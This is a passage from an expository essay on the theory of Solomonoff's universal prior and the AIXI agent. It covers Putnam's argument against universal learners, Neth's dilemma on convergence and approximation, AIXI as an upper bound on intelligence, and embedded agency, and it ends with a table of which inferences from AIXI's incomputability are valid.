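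M's predictions are no easier to approximate than the simpler mixture's if we choose the mixture's weights suitably, so one possible answer, that M is easier to approximate, fails for predictions. A forum post cited earlier claims that such a mixture has an anytime algorithm, and the following short argument (not in Sterkenburg's chapter) shows that one exists. For each program $e$ and string x, a machine with a halting oracle checks whether $e$ outputs a fraction strictly between 0 and 1 on every string no longer than x. If it does, the machine uses the output on x as the probability that the next bit is 1. If not, it uses 1/2. Every predictor in this list is computable, because a program that fails somewhere contributes only finitely many values before the switch to 1/2. For every computable measure, some predictor in the list gives every string at least a fixed positive fraction of the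 probability that the measure gives it. A weighted average of the list is therefore a true probability measure that learns every computable sequence, and it is limit computable.

M's one remaining advantage is that the prior itself is Σ1, but its predictions are Δ2, the same as those of the simpler mixture. We can build a mixture of environments in the same way. No environment in it would ever end, so the values V and W would agree, and an agent using it would have limit-computable near-optimal policies. Limit computability therefore doesn't require an ideal agent to consider environments that may end.

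### Which universal learning machine is impossible?

Putnam took his argument to rule out a "cleverest possible" learning machine. Sterkenburg distinguishes two meanings of that phrase. A predictor is universally reliable if its predictions converge to the true probabilities whenever a computable measure generates the data. It is universally optimal if, for every possible prediction method, its loss on any sequence exceeds that method's loss by at most a constant, as in the inequality above.

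Reliability requires an assumption about nature. The statistician Mark Schervish remarked that nature, as far as he knew, doesn't share the computability restrictions of statisticians. To claim optimality, we only need an assumption about predictors, and it is much more plausible that they are limited to what is computable. Sterkenburg compares the optimality argument to Hans Reichenbach's defence of induction. Reichenbach conceded that no method is certain to succeed, but hoped to show that induction succeeds if any method does.

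| What "universal" requires | Does such a predictor exist? |
|---|---|
| reliable for all computable measures | yes, for example M |
| reliable for all computable measures, and computable | no |
| optimal among computable predictors | yes, for example M |
| optimal among computable predictors, and computable | no |
| optimal among limit-computable predictors, and limit computable | no |
| optimal among predictors derived from lower semicomputable semimeasures, and itself derived from one | yes, M |

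The last row is the best case for Solomonoff, because M belongs to the class in which it is optimal. But this class is defined by how hard the predictors' priors are to compute, whereas a predictor has to supply conditional probabilities. M's conditional probabilities are limit computable but not lower semicomputable, and if we admit all limit-computable predictors, M is no longer optimal. On the adversarial sequence $z$ built from M's predictions, M's log loss is at least one bit at every step, while a limit-computable predictor that assigns $z$ probability 1 has zero loss. Sterkenburg argues that the same construction, with stronger oracles, works at every higher level of the hierarchy.

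Putnam's argument applies to levels of the hierarchy, but not to every class of predictors. For example, the class built from a reflective oracle contains a universal mixture of its own members. But the predictors in this class need an oracle, so his conclusion about computable machines still holds.

Putnam thought that the argument doesn't apply to scientists. They test hypotheses as people propose them and accept the first one that fits all the data so far, so they eventually accept any true computable hypothesis that someone proposes. In his earlier paper on Putnam, Sterkenburg replies that scientists and Bayesians are in the same position. If a fixed program proposes the hypotheses, the whole method is computable and fails on some computable sequence. If the proposals come from outside, a Bayesian can also add them to a prior as they arrive. So Putnam's argument rules out a fixed program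 that learns everything computable, but not an unlimited supply of new hypotheses from a source that isn't a program.

### Neth's dilemma

Solomonoff's prior faces two familiar complaints, and Neth argues that the standard replies to them conflict. The first is that the prior depends on which of infinitely many universal machines we choose. Suppose we have seen ten zeros. On a machine that resembles an ordinary programming language, "zeros forever" has a shorter program than "ten zeros, then ones forever". On another universal machine the second program is shorter, and 1 may be the more probable next bit under that machine's prior. Nelson Goodman made a similar point about language in 1955 with the word "grue", which applies to things that are green if observed before a certain time and blue otherwise.

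The usual reply is that these differences disappear with enough data. For any two universal machines, each machine's prior gives every string at least a fixed fraction of the probability that the other's prior gives it. Neth combines this fact with a 1962 theorem by David Blackwell and Lester Dubins. Under that theorem, if a probability measure P gives positive probability to every event that a measure Q does, then with probability 1 under Q, the largest difference between their probabilities for future events shrinks to 0 as data accumulate.

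Neth applies the theorem to normalised priors, but the proof has a gap there, because the constant-factor relation between the unnormalised priors doesn't automatically hold after normalisation. A weaker statement is enough for the reply. If a computable measure generates the data, then with probability 1 both priors converge to its probabilities for the next bit, and therefore to each other. Both versions need the qualification "with probability 1", because on some individual sequences two such priors disagree forever.

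The second complaint is that none of these priors is computable. The usual reply is to use a computable approximation, for example by stopping the search for short programs after a fixed time. But by Putnam's argument, any computable probability measure P gives probability 0 to some computable sequence, and another approximation Q may give that sequence positive probability. The condition of Blackwell and Dubins then fails, so P and Q are not guaranteed to converge.

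We can see this with two simple priors. Let P treat every bit as a fair coin flip. Let Q give probability 1/2 to P and 1/2 to the sequence of zeros. If a 1 ever appears, Q drops the second hypothesis and agrees with P from then on. If only zeros appear, the two grow apart:

| Zeros seen | Q: next bit is 0 | Q: all further bits are 0 | P: all further bits are 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0 |
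| 5 | 0.985 | 0.970 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.9995 | 0.999 | 0 |

Q gives probability 1/2 to this outcome, in which P and Q approach total disagreement as they are updated on the same evidence. Michael Nielsen and Rush Stewart proved in 2018 that whenever Q gives positive probability to something that has probability 0 under P, Q also gives positive probability to the largest disagreement between them tending to 1.

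A defender of Solomonoff therefore can't rely on both convergence and approximation. The convergence reply needs the incomputable priors, which no agent can use, and if agents use approximations instead, the choice of universal machine may matter forever. Neth adds that agreeing on a machine wouldn't be enough, because two ways of approximating the same prior may also give different predictions forever.

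One way to make the mixtures converge is to agree on a class of hypotheses in advance, such as all predictors that compute their $n$-th prediction within $n^3$ steps on a given machine. Any two mixtures that give each of these predictors a positive weight converge in Blackwell and Dubins's sense, and one can choose the weights so that both mixtures are computable. Neth anticipates such proposals and points out that if the mixtures agree about which events have probability 0, they all rule out the same computable sequences from the start, although Solomonoff's prior was supposed to rule out none.

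Another reply is that one's real probabilities remain Solomonoff's and the approximations are only tools for reporting them. Neth answers that a physical agent can probably represent and act on only a computable prior, so it's unclear in what sense the incomputable prior would be the agent's own. This answer is strong against someone who wants to build a Solomonoff predictor, but weaker against a theorist who uses the prior only to compare predictors. That theorist never claims to hold the prior, so they can give up this reply and keep the convergence reply.

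So the dilemma defeats the claim that Solomonoff found a prior that is both usable and free of substantive assumptions. Neth notes that the dilemma doesn't trouble Bayesians who already think of a prior as one person's assumptions. For AIXI, the convergence reply is weak even apart from incomputability, because Leike and Hutter know of no theorem that limits how much the choice of universal machine affects AIXI's behaviour.

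### AIXI as an upper bound

An ideal can also serve as an upper bound that nobody tries to reach, and Genewein and colleagues use AIXI this way. They measure intelligence by the Legg–Hutter score, which is an agent's average performance over all computable environments, with more weight on simpler ones. AIXI has the highest possible score, and they describe increasingly powerful artificial systems as approximating AIXI from below.

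Incomputability doesn't undermine this use. The score depends only on an agent's value before the first step, and by that measure the lookup tables described earlier can come arbitrarily close to AIXI. AIXI's score is therefore the least upper bound on the scores of computable agents.

The ceiling applies to an average, so it implies little about any single task. Genewein and colleagues concede that a specialised algorithm, such as a large neural network, may beat AIXI on a particular set of benchmarks, but they expect AIXI to overtake it as the set becomes broader. They also insist that, because AIXI is a learning algorithm, the fair comparison is with a network's whole training procedure, or between a trained network and an AIXI that has seen the same training data. The average also depends on the choice of universal machine, so Leike and Hutter call the score entirely subjective.

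Incomputability does matter when we ask how far a system falls short of the ideal. Genewein and colleagues compare the theory of AIXI to thermodynamics, which isn't enough to build a modern engine. But engineers can use thermodynamics to calculate an engine's maximum efficiency. A heat engine that works between 600 and 300 kelvin can be at most 50 per cent efficient, so an engineer who measures 40 per cent knows that it can improve by at most ten percentage points.

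Nobody can calculate the corresponding number for Solomonoff's prior M. If a compression program of one million bits predicts a large file with a total loss of eight million bits, M's loss on that file is at most about nine million bits. But it might be only a thousand bits, if some short program that nobody has found prints the file.

No reliable procedure can exclude such cases in general. Suppose a procedure could certify, for strings of its choice, that M's loss exceeds L bits. We could then write a program that contains the number L, searches for the first certified string and prints it. This program needs about $2\log_2 L$ bits plus a constant, which is less than L when L is large. But M's loss on a string is never greater than the length of a program that prints it, so the certificate would be false. Solomonoff wrote in 1997 that his prior can serve as "a kind of 'gold standard'" for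 systems of induction, but beyond a certain point, no test can show that a system comes close to it.

### Is every predictor an approximation?

Genewein and colleagues also suggest that training a very large model to predict text from the internet can be viewed as a resource-bounded approximation of universal compression, one that improves with scale. Sterkenburg thinks descriptions of this kind are empty. Given any computable predictor, we can design a universal machine that runs this predictor when its input begins with 1 and imitates all other machines only after a thousand zeros. If we keep only programs shorter than a thousand bits in the sum that defines M, only the chosen predictor is left. Every computable predictor is therefore an approximation of some Solomonoff prior.

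The description has content if we fix the universal machine and the method of approximation before we look at the predictor, because it could then turn out to be false. But we would have to argue for that machine, and Sterkenburg points out that this looks very much like arguing for a particular inductive bias, which the appeal to a universal prior was meant to avoid.

Sterkenburg discusses a study in which Chris Mingard and others chose a neural network's parameters at random. They found that functions with short descriptions, as measured by a standard compression method, came up far more often than complicated ones. Sterkenburg accepts that this may help explain why such networks generalise well. But he denies that we learn anything more by calling the bias a proxy for Solomonoff's prior, because the guarantee that makes that prior special doesn't carry over to any computable method. In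 his view, the advice to approximate the prior then reduces to including as many hypotheses as possible. He recommends studying the biases that learning methods actually have and asking which data they suit.

This criticism is fair against anyone who tries to explain a working system's success by its resemblance to M. The theorems about M still hold, and AIXI can still be used as an upper bound on performance.

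### An agent outside its own world

Nate Soares and Benya Fallenstein, and later Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant, raised a different objection, known as the problem of embedded agency. A real agent is part of the world it acts in. Its computer takes up space, uses energy and can break, and other agents may inspect it. AIXI exchanges actions and percepts with its environment but does its reasoning outside it. Genewein and colleagues list a closely related problem among the theory's shortcomings. AIXI doesn't belong to the class of environments it considers, so it can't consider itself as part of the world or recognise another AIXI there.

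That last problem does follow from incomputability, given that ξ contains only lower semicomputable environments. Suppose an environment shows our agent every action of a second AIXI and is otherwise deterministic and computable. If the environment were lower semicomputable, a program could raise its lower bounds on the probabilities of the possible percepts until one exceeded 1/2, and so compute the second AIXI's action. AIXI is incomputable, so no such program exists and the environment isn't in ξ.

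But a computable agent can also fall outside its own hypothesis class. Take an agent whose hypotheses are all programs of at most 100 bits that need at most a million steps. Running each hypothesis once takes the agent about $10^{36}$ steps, so no hypothesis has enough time to imitate the agent. An agent with a reflective oracle, on the other hand, is incomputable but belongs to its own class. The problem depends on whether the class can represent the agent's own reasoning. Genewein and colleagues cite *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* as extending the theory to agents that can reason about other universal agents and about themselves as part of the world.

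The other parts of the objection don't depend on incomputability. Suppose a robot could drop an anvil on the computer that controls it. The mixture ξ contains environments in which every reward after that is 0, so AIXI can represent the result and will avoid it if its past percepts make such environments likely. But it has no hypothesis in which this computer produces its choices. It can't learn about the danger by trying, so it has to infer it from other evidence. MC-AIXI-CTW, which runs on ordinary computers, separates agent and environment in the same way.

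AIXI's planning also assumes that it will choose the best action after every future history. Its hypotheses could represent a hardware fault that made it choose badly only as a change in how the world responds to its actions. Any agent that plans on this assumption has the same limitation, and the mistake is more serious for a computable agent because it runs on actual hardware.

Some versions of the objection make sense only for computable agents. Soares asked how an agent could negotiate with someone who can read its code. AIXI has no code, so the question can only be about AIXItl or another approximation, and the answer may depend on how that approximation works. Similarly, an agent that already takes the best action has no reason to improve itself by rewriting its program, so we can't learn from AIXI how a system with limited computing power would do so.

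Embeddedness does narrow what AIXI is an upper bound on. The bound is over policies, so two programs with the same policy get the same score, even if one uses a thousand times as much electricity. If an agent can gain or lose by how it computes as well as by what it does, the bound doesn't cover those gains and losses.

### What follows from "AIXI is incomputable"

The table sorts some conclusions that people might draw from AIXI's incomputability. A conclusion can be true even if the inference is invalid.

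| "AIXI is incomputable, therefore …" | Inference | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| no program gives AIXI's action after every history | valid | This is what it means for the policy to be incomputable. |
| no program is nearly optimal after every history | invalid, but true | AIMU can be incomputable when exact and computable with a tolerance. For AIXI, the conclusion needs a separate proof. |
| no program's guesses converge to good actions | invalid | Limit-computable policies can be incomputable, and with the value V some nearly optimal policy for AIXI is limit computable. |
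| every agent we can run fails in some computable environment | invalid, but true | The adversary exploits the running agent's own computability and would exist whatever the level of AIXI. |
| AIXI is useless as a guide to research | invalid | MC-AIXI-CTW took its structure from AIXI. |
| AIXI can't be an upper bound | invalid | A maximum can exist without a program that attains it. |
| AIXI can't recognise another AIXI in its world | valid for ξ | Every environment in ξ is lower semicomputable. With a reflective oracle, the inference fails. |
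| AIXI would carelessly destroy its own computer | invalid | Its hypotheses include the loss of all later rewards. Whether it expects that loss depends on its prior and its evidence. |
| AIXI's choices depend on an arbitrary universal machine | invalid, but true | The choices of an agent with a computable mixture also depend on the weights. |
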